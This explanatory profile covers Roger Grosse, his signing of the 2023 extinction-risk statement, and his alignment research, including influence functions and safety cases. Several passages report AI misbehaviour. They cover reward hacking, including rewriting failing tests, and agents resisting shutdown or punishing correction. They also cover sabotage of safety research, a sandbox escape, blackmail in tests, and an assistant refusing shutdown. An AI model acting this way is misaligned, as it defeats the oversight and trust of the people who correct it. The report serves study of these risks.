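# Roger Grosse and the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI

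## What the 2023 statement says and how Grosse signed it

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence declaration about human extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of researchers, company executives and public figures signed it, including Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto professor who works on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Grosse also works for Anthropic, a San Francisco company that builds AI systems, so he is both an academic and an industry signatory.

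### Grosse and the Center for AI Safety

Grosse has degrees in symbolic systems and computer science from Stanford and a doctorate from MIT, according to *Roger Grosse*, a profile by CIFAR. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2017. He came to Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher, according to the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse*, and is now an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a founding member of the Vector Institute, the city's AI research institute. For most of his career he has studied how neural networks, which are layered mathematical models, change during training, and how to make training faster and its results more reliable. Grosse writes on his own page that he now applies this knowledge to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. He joined Anthropic's alignment team during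 a sabbatical, according to *What Now?*, a University of Toronto podcast series on AI. This was in 2023, and by the end of May he was using the company's name alongside the university's.

The Center for AI Safety does research, lobbies, and tries to get more people to study AI's dangers. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it described its mission as reducing "societal-scale risk from AI". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke for the statement in the press. David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, came up with the idea of using a single sentence, which he hoped would draw wider agreement than a letter.

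### The text and the list of names

The 2023 statement is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) told Fortune readers that he was quoting the whole document, not an excerpt.

The Center gave two purposes for the statement in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The first was to open up discussion. Experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing many risks from AI, but the Center wrote that people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones, and that a short statement might help. The second was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge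 when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Many researchers may privately worry about extinction while each supposes that the others would laugh, and a public list of names removes that supposition for all of them at once. Hendrycks described the statement to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

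Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when it was released. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The Center verified signers through email confirmation or personal contact. Someone helping the organisers wrote at the time that the organisers also left people below a certain professional standing off the list. The list therefore includes only some of the people who sent in the form, and its length is a poor guide to how many researchers agreed.

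The Center for AI Safety sorted nearly all the signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk* into two categories, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Executives appear in both categories. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has a research background, is listed as an AI scientist, while Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as a notable figure. The full version of the statement lists Grosse under "AI Scientists" as "Associate Professor of Computer Science, University of Toronto and Anthropic". This description combines his academic post with his job at Anthropic, as does the entry for Samuel Bowman, listed as an associate professor at "NYU and Anthropic". The list therefore doesn't show in which capacity Grosse signed, if he drew any such distinction himself.

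Grosse had signed by 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) already included his entry, in the same words, in a copy of the page that the Internet Archive saved that day. The accessible version of that copy is on an unofficial mirror site, which would be weak evidence alone, but the entry exactly matches the one in the Center's own full list as of October 2024. How the statement reached Grosse is unknown. Roose reported that the organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then spread to several major AI companies, where some employees signed. Grosse had connections to both the companies and the experts, the latter through Hinton, an emeritus professor in his field at Toronto.

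By January 2026 the Center for AI Safety had cut the list displayed on the page to 50 names, and Grosse's is no longer among them. The cut looks mechanical, since the 50 are the first 49 names on the full list, in the same order, plus Hendrycks at the end. Grosse was about 140th on the full list, so his absence does not suggest that he withdrew his signature.

### What a signer affirms

Signers agreed that people should work on "mitigating" the risk, which means reducing it, by whatever method. Someone who wants to halt AI development could sign, and so could someone who wants to continue it with better safety research. Grosse's employer, Anthropic, builds the kind of system at issue, but signing did not commit him to the view that it should stop.

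The phrase "the risk of extinction" presupposes that such a risk exists, so a person who put the chance at zero could not sincerely sign, but the statement sets no minimum above zero. In a simple expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, a one percent chance that eight billion people die counts as much as the certain death of 80 million. Someone who reasons this way can sign with full conviction whether they put the chance at one percent or fifty. "Extinction" means the death of all humans, so it excludes mass unemployment, dictatorship and even a war that kills half the world.

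The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, or when. A signer might fear a rogue AI, meaning a system that carries out a harmful plan no human intended, or people who use an obedient system to design a pathogen. A signer could expect the danger in five years or in fifty. Krueger, who had pushed for the statement, was himself undecided about the kind of risk. "I'm not wedded to some particular kind of risk," he said in a report that PBS carried, and he added that AI systems would not need to be self-aware or set their own goals to threaten humanity.

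"Should be a global priority" is a fairly modest claim about what people ought to do. The word "a" leaves room for other priorities, and "global" implies that one country or company cannot deal with the problem alone. The signer endorses no treaty, licence, tax or research programme. Hendrycks called for guardrails and new institutions in the press release, and asked for the level of effort that the world had given to nuclear risks, but the signers did not put their names to those recommendations.

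The closing comparison is the least clear part. It most naturally means that governments should treat extinction from AI as they treat pandemics and nuclear war, as something that warrants ongoing effort. The Center chose a stronger reading for the headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the dangers themselves. Bruce Schneier, a signer and security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote on his blog soon after the release that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". If a careful reader could sign a 22-word sentence without focusing on its central noun, a signature is uncertain evidence that the signer endorsed even its literal content.

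The statement also does not rank extinction above the harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The Center for AI Safety's press release called it crucial to address present harms too, and Hendrycks asked governments and companies to confront both. Some critics nevertheless saw the statement as a way to draw attention away from present harms, and others dismissed the company signatures as marketing. These objections concern the statement's effect on public debate, and they could be correct even if everything in the statement is true.

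### Why the Center kept it short

Hendrycks told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or remedies but shared a general concern. He decided against "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message.

Whoever signs a statement accepts all of its claims, so adding a claim can reduce the number of willing signers but never increase it. Suppose 1,000 researchers would sign a one-claim statement, and each further claim puts off a fifth of those who remain. After five more claims, about 330 would be left. If an organiser wants to make a shared worry common knowledge, most of the statement's value comes from how many people sign it.

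The statement's wording makes it hard to infer what a particular signer believes. A signature is evidence of a view only to the extent that people who hold that view are more likely to sign than people who don't. If, for example, six in ten researchers who put the chance of extinction at 30 percent would sign, and four in ten of those who put it at 2 percent, then learning that a researcher signed multiplies the odds that he holds the higher estimate by only 1.5. (These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) Had the Center written "a risk of at least ten percent", hardly anyone in the lower group could have signed honestly, so a signature would have been much stronger evidence, but the list would also have been much shorter. Grosse's signature is good evidence that he thought the risk was real and was willing to say so publicly, but poor evidence of how large he thought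 it was or what he wanted done about it.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Two months earlier another group had tried the opposite approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), the week before. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also made a long list of demands on governments, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal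 liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

Signing that letter meant taking a position on what should happen, for how long, and who should enforce it, which left plenty to disagree with. Altman complained that the text lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Roose noted that few people at the leading AI companies had signed. Altman did sign the Center's sentence in May. Bengio signed both, as did Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The difference between the two texts was especially large for an Anthropic employee, since supporting the pause would have meant asking his own employer to stop training its most powerful models.

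Whether Grosse signed the March letter is unresolved. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of an early version of the list, has about 1,340 entries. It includes two other Toronto professors, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, but not Grosse. His absence is slight evidence that he didn't sign, since colleagues at his university signed early. But the letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, so the early copy covers only about four percent of them, and he may have signed later. It would be a mistake to say that he rejected the pause but accepted the statement.

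Grosse has not explained in any known post or interview why he signed the 2023 statement, and his own page does not mention it. The closest he comes is in a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Roger Grosse*, where he explains why he cares about existential safety and urges preparation well before machines become smarter than people. The profile lists him as an assistant professor, but the Center already listed him as an associate professor in May 2023, so he probably wrote his answer before the statement existed.

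## Why Grosse thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic

In his Future of Life Institute profile, Grosse wrote that people had built dangerous technologies before, but none that "deliberately pursued long-term goals" that might conflict with human goals. He thought machines smarter than people would probably arrive within a few decades, and he called early preparation "our only hope for a good outcome". The profile almost certainly dates from 2021. The institute keeps his photograph in a folder for September 2021, and the timestamp in the file name corresponds to 29 September, twenty months before the 2023 statement.

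The argument depends mostly on the point about goals. A machine with a long-term goal might try to get around engineers who were shutting it down, if they were keeping it from reaching that goal. A nuclear reactor can kill many people, but it does not try to avoid being shut down.

Grosse gave a longer version that same month in a seminar, *How can deep learning research inform long-term AI safety?* (2021), at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre that studies technology and society. He wrote in the abstract that once AI systems far surpass people across enough skills, "we may no longer be in control" if their objectives run against ours. He thought that fixing problems as they appear, the usual approach to a new technology, would not work here, presumably because people who have lost control can't correct the design. He put this scenario "probably decades or more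 into the future".

The seminar also covered mesa-optimization, one way such objectives might arise. A developer trains a system to do well on some measure, and the system does well by running its own internal search for ways to reach a different objective. Grosse compared this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced people who can want things that do nothing for their genes. He called the problem "still hypothetical". His reading list included a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on why capable agents with very different goals would seek similar things, such as their own survival, and a 2019 paper on mesa-optimization by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

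These two short texts are the only known accounts of his reasons from before he signed. Everything below comes from 2024 or later, when he also worked for Anthropic.

### What changed by 2024

Grosse taught a graduate course on AI alignment at the University of Toronto in winter 2024 (*Past Courses*) and explained why in *About This Course*. He wrote that most current harms come from what systems are designed to do. For example, software that analyses consumers' data threatens privacy, and software that makes decisions about people can be biased. He called these problems pressing, but thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a single system that can act competently across many fields, added two new ones. First, a general system can be dangerous in a field its developers never thought to test, such as biotechnology or cyberwarfare. Second, systems built in the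 next few years could plausibly pursue goals without human oversight.

Generality matters because it makes a system harder to test. The developer of a program that reads X-rays knows what can go wrong and can check whether it misses tumours, but the developer of a general system has no such list of possible failures. If the system also acts by itself, nobody may be watching when it does something the developer forgot to check.

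Grosse added, in a light parenthetical remark, that people could instead "coordinate to prevent such a future until we're ready". This goes further than the 2023 statement, which doesn't mention delay.

Grosse described his change of mind in an interview with University of Toronto Magazine, published in its spring 2024 issue as part of a package called *AI Everywhere*. He had followed the debate for a long time and had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful AI "would probably end badly for us", but he hadn't believed such AI would come soon. In 2019, he said, he would have told people that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could do amazing things but couldn't reason. By 2024 he thought it made sense to say that a model reasons if it works through a problem step by step as a person would.

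The 2021 texts support what Grosse said in the interview about his past views, since he accepted the danger then but thought it was decades away. So his alarm grew mainly because he came to expect the danger sooner. He gives the same reason on his page, where he writes that, because AI is progressing so fast, alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now".

In the magazine interview, Grosse also discussed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist in 2023 that it wanted to be human and was afraid of being shut down. He thought the chatbot had probably picked up this theme from its training data, and didn't think it was conscious or afraid. He was working on influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples contributed most to an output, partly to check such guesses. He would find it "much more concerning" if training had rewarded self-preservation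 and so produced a survival instinct. A chatbot with a survival instinct would have a reason to act on what it said, unlike one that was only imitating science fiction.

Grosse thinks it can make sense to say that a model has goals even if there is "nobody home". His Toronto colleague Sheila McIlraith illustrated this in the same article with an example from Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch coffee will also adopt the goal of getting to the front of the queue, and may hurt people to get there if its instructions don't rule that out.

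### The podcast and the safety panel

On the University of Toronto podcast in 2024, Grosse said that working on AI systems while investigating their safety is a "difficult needle to thread". As models become more capable, he said, developers have to secure them against bad actors and make sure the models "won't intentionally carry out harmful plans". He treats misuse and rogue AI as separate problems, and protecting a model from theft does not prevent it from carrying out harmful plans of its own.

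On 10 September 2024 he joined McIlraith and Sedef Kocak of the Vector Institute on a public panel about whether anyone can ensure that AI is safe. Fuentes Peralta (2024), in *The Intersection of Innovation and Ethics*, quoted his warning that "in five years from now" there could be very powerful systems that would be hard to control. This warning is not directly comparable with his 2021 forecast of "decades or more", because he was then estimating when machines would probably be far more capable than people, not when they might become hard to control.

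*Techophilosophy* (2024), an account of the evening for a student newsletter, reports that Grosse explained Anthropic's AI safety levels, which are modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. At level 1, a system poses no serious risk. He put the systems of the time at level 2, which meant that they showed no immediate catastrophic capabilities but needed constant testing. Level 3 would begin when people could easily misuse a system, for instance to speed up weapons manufacturing. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but it might include systems that carry out a plan from start to finish on their own.

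Grosse said the early reasoning behind worries about AI had its roots in philosophy, not science fiction, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics*. Researchers had no data on systems that did not exist yet, so they used thought experiments, such as an AI that does everything in service of one assigned role. He called this reasoning careful, but a sceptic could reply that it may not apply to the machines people actually build. McIlraith told the same audience that the existential risks people voice don't always match the views of expert technologists.

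Grosse said nobody knows how to demonstrate that the models of the next few years will be safe. So developers who say "Trust us" are not, in his view, offering "a good foundation for policy", and that applies to his own employer as much as to any other developer.

### How a language model might go rogue

Five weeks later, on 16 October 2024, Grosse tried to connect the thought experiments to real systems in a University of Toronto talk, *On the origin of rogue AI* (2024). He began with the sceptics' objection that the classical arguments concern idealised agents that plan far ahead, which large language models don't much resemble. In his abstract, he explains in two dense sentences how a language model could still go rogue. The account below fills in the details with standard ideas from information theory and evolutionary computation.

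The argument starts with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Grosse claims that this makes complex behaviours "more compressible", meaning they have shorter descriptions. For example, a full description of the behaviour "keep two sets of accounts and show the auditor the clean one" for an untrained network would have to explain what accounts, auditors and deceit are. A pre-trained model already has those concepts, so a sentence or a small adjustment to the network is nearly enough.

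The shorter the description of a behaviour, the more easily a search can find it by chance. If the description takes *n* bits, or yes-or-no choices, a blind guess gets them all right with probability 2^-n. As an invented example, suppose a behaviour takes 1,000 bits to specify before pre-training and 20 bits afterwards. Before pre-training, a guess succeeds with probability 2^-1000, or about one in 10^301, which is effectively never. Afterwards, the probability is 2^-20, or about one in a million, so ten million guesses would find the behaviour nine or ten times on average.

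Because training does better than blind guessing, Grosse next considers what he calls "fitness landscapes". These are imaginary maps on which every possible version of a system has a height equal to its score. An evolutionary search makes small random changes, keeps the versions that score higher, and repeats. If only the version with all 1,000 bits right earns any score, the landscape is a plain with a single spike, and the search is no better than guessing. But if each correct bit adds a little to the score, the search can try the bits one by one and reach the top in about 1,000 steps.

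Grosse argues that pre-training makes the landscape smoother, replacing isolated spikes with gradual slopes. Randomly changing one character of a computer program usually breaks it, while changing one word of an instruction to a competent assistant usually produces slightly different but still sensible work. A pre-trained model resembles the assistant. Small changes make it a bit bolder or a bit more evasive, and a search can score these intermediate behaviors and build on them. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts so that similar ones become more likely, is roughly this kind of search.

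He names three tendencies that such a search could produce. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests that its program keeps failing. A search based only on the score does not favor honest work over this kind of cheating.

Consequentialism here means a way of making decisions, not a moral theory. The agent predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one whose result best serves its goal. This method can replace thousands of separate rules, so it is short to describe and useful on many tasks. It also makes the classical arguments about planners apply again, because an agent that chooses actions by their results has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

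Punishment means harming another agent for what it did, even if this also harms the punisher, so that it behaves differently next time. The threat of punishment can keep agents to an agreement when they deal with each other repeatedly. An AI that punished people for correcting it would give them a reason not to correct it.

Grosse concludes that, if all this is right, further scaling of language models will open up catastrophic risks that had been "limited to philosophical thought experiments". His 2021 seminar covered a similar concern, mesa-optimization, in which a process that selects for one goal produces an agent that pursues another. The newer argument adds a reason to expect this from language models in particular.

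### How well the argument holds up

Grosse presents the argument as a hypothesis, and some parts of it are much firmer than others. The claim that pre-training shortens descriptions is hard to dispute, since anyone who has got a working program from a one-sentence request has seen the effect. The claim about smoothness is shakier, because a short description doesn't guarantee that partial progress is rewarded. A combination lock with a 20-bit code, for example, gives no credit for a near miss. Researchers would have to measure whether small changes to a model lead gradually towards, say, long-range planning.

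The argument also has a gap. Pre-training makes good behaviour easy to describe too, and "do the task honestly and stop when told" is about as short as any instruction to cheat. Which behaviour the search finds then depends on which scores higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest agent solves 60 percent of its tasks, while a cheating agent gets full marks unless the graders catch it, in which case it gets nothing. Cheating scores higher on average as long as the graders catch fewer than 40 percent of cheats. If honest agents improve until they solve 95 percent, honesty scores higher once the graders catch more than 5 percent. So better models have less to gain from cheating, but they are probably also better at hiding it, and Grosse's argument doesn't show which effect is larger.

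In the most relevant experiment, Grosse's employer, Anthropic, trained a model in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. Owain Evans, who studies how bad behaviour spreads within models, described the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The model went on to misbehave much more broadly, and when Anthropic's researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it would try to sabotage the work. This supports Grosse's claim that training can produce reward hacking, and it suggests that worse behaviour can come with it.

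Evans's explanation fits the compression idea surprisingly well. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, he thinks further training sometimes changes which character the model takes itself to be playing. He told 80,000 Hours that evil is a "complicated, multifaceted thing", yet researchers can find something like a single knob that turns it up or down. Because one knob controls a whole range of bad behaviour, that behaviour is highly compressible.

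But Evans also guesses that most of a model's sophisticated agency works through such characters, not through an alien agent underneath. If so, a rogue language model would be closer to a villain copied from human writing than to a planner that a search had created from scratch. He allows that reward hacking may be an exception. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that only has a habit of writing in the expected answers to faulty tests from one that wants reward, or wants its developers to select it. Only a model with such wants is a consequentialist in Grosse's sense, so a habit of cheating is weak evidence that a model is one.

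There is now also a case from outside the laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fortune (2026) called it a tangible example of how AI can go rogue. The episode fits Grosse's account, because an agent that chooses actions by their results might well break out if that would help it reach its goal. It fits equally well with an agent that imitated the many hackers in its training data. But it does show that agents can take serious unauthorised actions without first becoming the idealised planners of the classical arguments.

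*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models as of summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently reviewed the assessment. The finding is evidence against the view that language models were already likely to cause a disaster. Grosse's claim was about what further scaling would bring, so it could still be true even if the risk was low in 2025.

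### "Catastrophic" and "extinction"

The 2023 statement is about extinction, but Grosse usually says "catastrophic". He used that word in the magazine and in the abstract on rogue AI, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that made him a fellow in 2024, describes his project in terms of "potentially catastrophic capabilities". On the panel he spoke of "long-term existential risks", which is closer to the statement, since philosophers usually define an existential risk as a risk of extinction or of permanent ruin on a comparable scale. He does not use the word "extinction" in any of these places.

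A catastrophe can be far less severe than extinction. Under one definition, from a document that METR hosts, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. A bad enough cyberattack would qualify. Extinction would kill roughly a million times as many people as that definition requires. Someone could fear AI catastrophes of that kind and still consider extinction impossible.

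Grosse's use of the word "catastrophic" may only reflect where he works. Bowman and colleagues also write of "catastrophic outcomes", while Grosse's two 2021 texts discuss losing control and don't use the word. This is a guess, though, since those two short texts are the only ones from before he joined Anthropic.

Grosse is not known to have given a probability for either outcome. His closest remark is that very powerful AI "would probably end badly for us", which sounds like more than 50 percent. But the remark is conditional on such systems existing, he only "sort of" accepted it, and "badly" could include many outcomes besides extinction. If "probably" meant 60 percent, to pick a figure for illustration, the chance of extinction given very powerful AI would be 0.6 percent if one bad ending in a hundred were extinction, and 54 percent if nine in ten were. The probability in the Schmidt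 Sciences project is the chance that a particular model does something rare, such as carrying out a malign plan.

Some of Grosse's colleagues have been more forthcoming. Hubinger, whose paper Grosse assigned in 2021 and who now works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). He added that the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence built by AI systems that improve themselves. His estimate can't be taken as Grosse's, and even published estimates are hard to compare. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human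 control over society. The outcome Grosse described in 2021, in which people "may no longer be in control", would count as doom only under the broader definition.

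## Grosse's safety research, his job at Anthropic and other joint statements

Grosse's work is better evidence than his signature of how seriously he takes the risk, because changing research fields takes much longer than signing a statement. He spent most of his career studying how neural networks train, but the four research questions he now lists on his page are all about safety. They are how to find the training examples responsible for a surprising behaviour, how to assure the safety of systems capable of "strategic deception", how to get reliable information out of models that people don't fully trust, and how to remove dangerous information from a trained model.

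Grosse received his 2024 fellowship from AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, for a project on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. According to Schmidt Sciences, developers of AGI will need to make such arguments but lack the algorithms to do so. Grosse proposed to work on two of the missing methods, one for determining what a stage of training has changed in a model and another for finding, or at least setting an upper limit on, the probability of rare but dangerous behaviour.

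Developers test a model far less than the public uses it, so their tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a one percent chance of catching it, but 100 million users having one conversation each would see it about 100 times. Grosse co-wrote *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which offers a partial solution. The researchers estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the prompts most likely to produce it to forecast what a much larger number of prompts would produce. Such a forecast could fail badly if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

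For Anthropic's alignment research blog, Grosse has also sketched three safety cases against sabotage by a model. He wrote that none of them fully succeeds.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Grosse's best-known safety paper came out in August 2023, ten weeks after the 2023 statement, so he was almost certainly working on it when he signed. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked how a model's answer would change if its developers added one more copy of a given text to the training data. Retraining the model for every text would settle the matter but cost far too much. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model:

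influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, and *z* is a training text. *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text. Its gradient, ∇*L*, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction, so the parameters change in a way that improves the prediction.

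**H**, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the move in directions where a small change would worsen the model's other predictions. The quantity the researchers want to explain is *f*, here the logarithm of the probability of a particular answer, and ∇*f* points in the direction that makes that answer more likely. The influence is large and positive if learning the text would push the model towards giving that answer.

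Suppose a model had only one parameter, with ∇*f* = 2, ∇*L* = −6 and **H** = 4. The influence would be −2 × (1/4) × (−6) = 3. If **H** were 40, because changing the parameter would raise the loss on the rest of the data more sharply, the influence would be only 0.3. Dividing the influence by the number of training texts gives the estimated effect of adding one copy of the text.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian **H** has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so no computer could store or invert it. Grosse and James Martens had faced a similar problem years earlier while trying to speed up training. Their 2015 method, K-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of about a million entries each replace one with a trillion. Grosse built on this work when he moved into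 alignment. The 2023 paper uses a refined version of K-FAC, which was about as accurate as the usual method and at least ten times faster.

The team studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Until then, no one had used influence functions on a model with more than 300 million parameters.

In one of their examples, a user told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, claiming it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential texts only shared words with this answer. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing".

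For the largest model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert while a snake watches him. This second text doesn't involve AI, so the model seems to have drawn on a general idea of wanting to survive. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also reports that when the team translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, the same English texts influenced the translated answers, much more strongly in the larger models.

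A great many texts each contributed a little to the assistant's answer, and it was not reciting any one of them. On the paper's scale, a score of 1 means that one extra copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text scored above 1 for the eight answers whose scores the researchers plotted.

### What influence functions can show about motives

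Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions in its training data, not planning for its own survival. They called their results "weak evidence" against planning. If the answer had come from a plan, they would have expected the most influential training texts to include some about complex plans, and they found none. But a model might learn to plan from so many examples that none stood out, and the results would then look much the same. The researchers preferred imitation because it was the simpler explanation. That reasoning is reasonable for interpreting one strange answer, but it would be weak support for a safety case.

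The method also left out fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a chatbot behaves. The researchers analysed pre-trained models, while the assistant was a larger model that had been fine-tuned. Their results therefore concern how a model could come to produce such an answer, not why the assistant gave it. The survival instinct that Grosse described to University of Toronto Magazine would come from rewards in training, which developers apply mainly in fine-tuning, so the 2023 method could easily miss it.

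Imitation can be harmful too, because a model that copies Hal while it controls real software could resist shutdown just as effectively as one that wanted to survive. Anthropic later faced a version of this problem when its model Claude attempted blackmail in tests. According to The Next Web (2026), the company's researchers blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also found that training Claude on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its alignment, even though the stories were very unlike the tests. This is better evidence that stories shape behaviour than influence scores are, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail.

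Other researchers, Li, Zhao and colleagues, tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They gave two technical reasons, which were errors in approximating the Hessian and fine-tuning that may not have converged. A more basic reason was that influence functions estimate changes in a model's parameters, which don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour. Grosse and colleagues had already warned that their estimates hold only close to the trained model and can't capture large reorganisations during training.

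Grosse helped develop one response, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), with Juhan Bae and two other researchers. Their method approximates the successive stages of training instead of relying only on the finished model. *Concept Influence* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, traces broad traits such as "evil" back to training data. Its simplest versions run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods, with competitive accuracy when the training data resemble the test data.

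In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a model's answer back to its training texts. They train the model slightly towards and away from that answer, then check which texts it now predicts better or worse. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence. But three years after Grosse's paper, they still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem", and that was the first question on his list.

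### The Oxford statement

The 2023 statement doesn't show what Grosse wanted done about the risk. A text he signed five months later is much more specific. It came from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), one purpose of the meeting was to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

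The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text of the joint statement and lists its 19 signatories. It includes Grosse's posts at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute but not his job at Anthropic, which the Center for AI Safety had listed in May. He may have attended only as an academic, or the organisers may have used his university biography.

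The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", which gives the danger a rough date that the 2023 statement lacks. They then asked governments to:

- require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
- monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of the most advanced developers;
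- set red lines, and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, along with all its copies.

Developers of the most advanced models would also have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross those lines. The signatories called on leading developers, a group that included Grosse's employer, Anthropic, to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

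The Oxford statement is the best evidence of which policies Grosse supported in 2023, because the people at the meeting produced it themselves. A member of a group of 19 has far more chance to object to a clause than one of several hundred people who receive a finished sentence. The statement is still a compromise, as every joint text is, and some signatories may have disliked parts of it.

### Three later letters

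In September 2024 about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. They wrote that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm, and should put reasonable safeguards in place. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* named three signers, including Hinton. It did not name Grosse, but he could still have signed.

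The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 went further than either text Grosse signed in 2023. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. It is not established whether Grosse was one of them.

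*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter for employees of AI companies, was published on 28 July 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The list has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. It does not name Grosse, but it names at least six of his co-authors on the influence functions paper, including Hubinger and Bowman.

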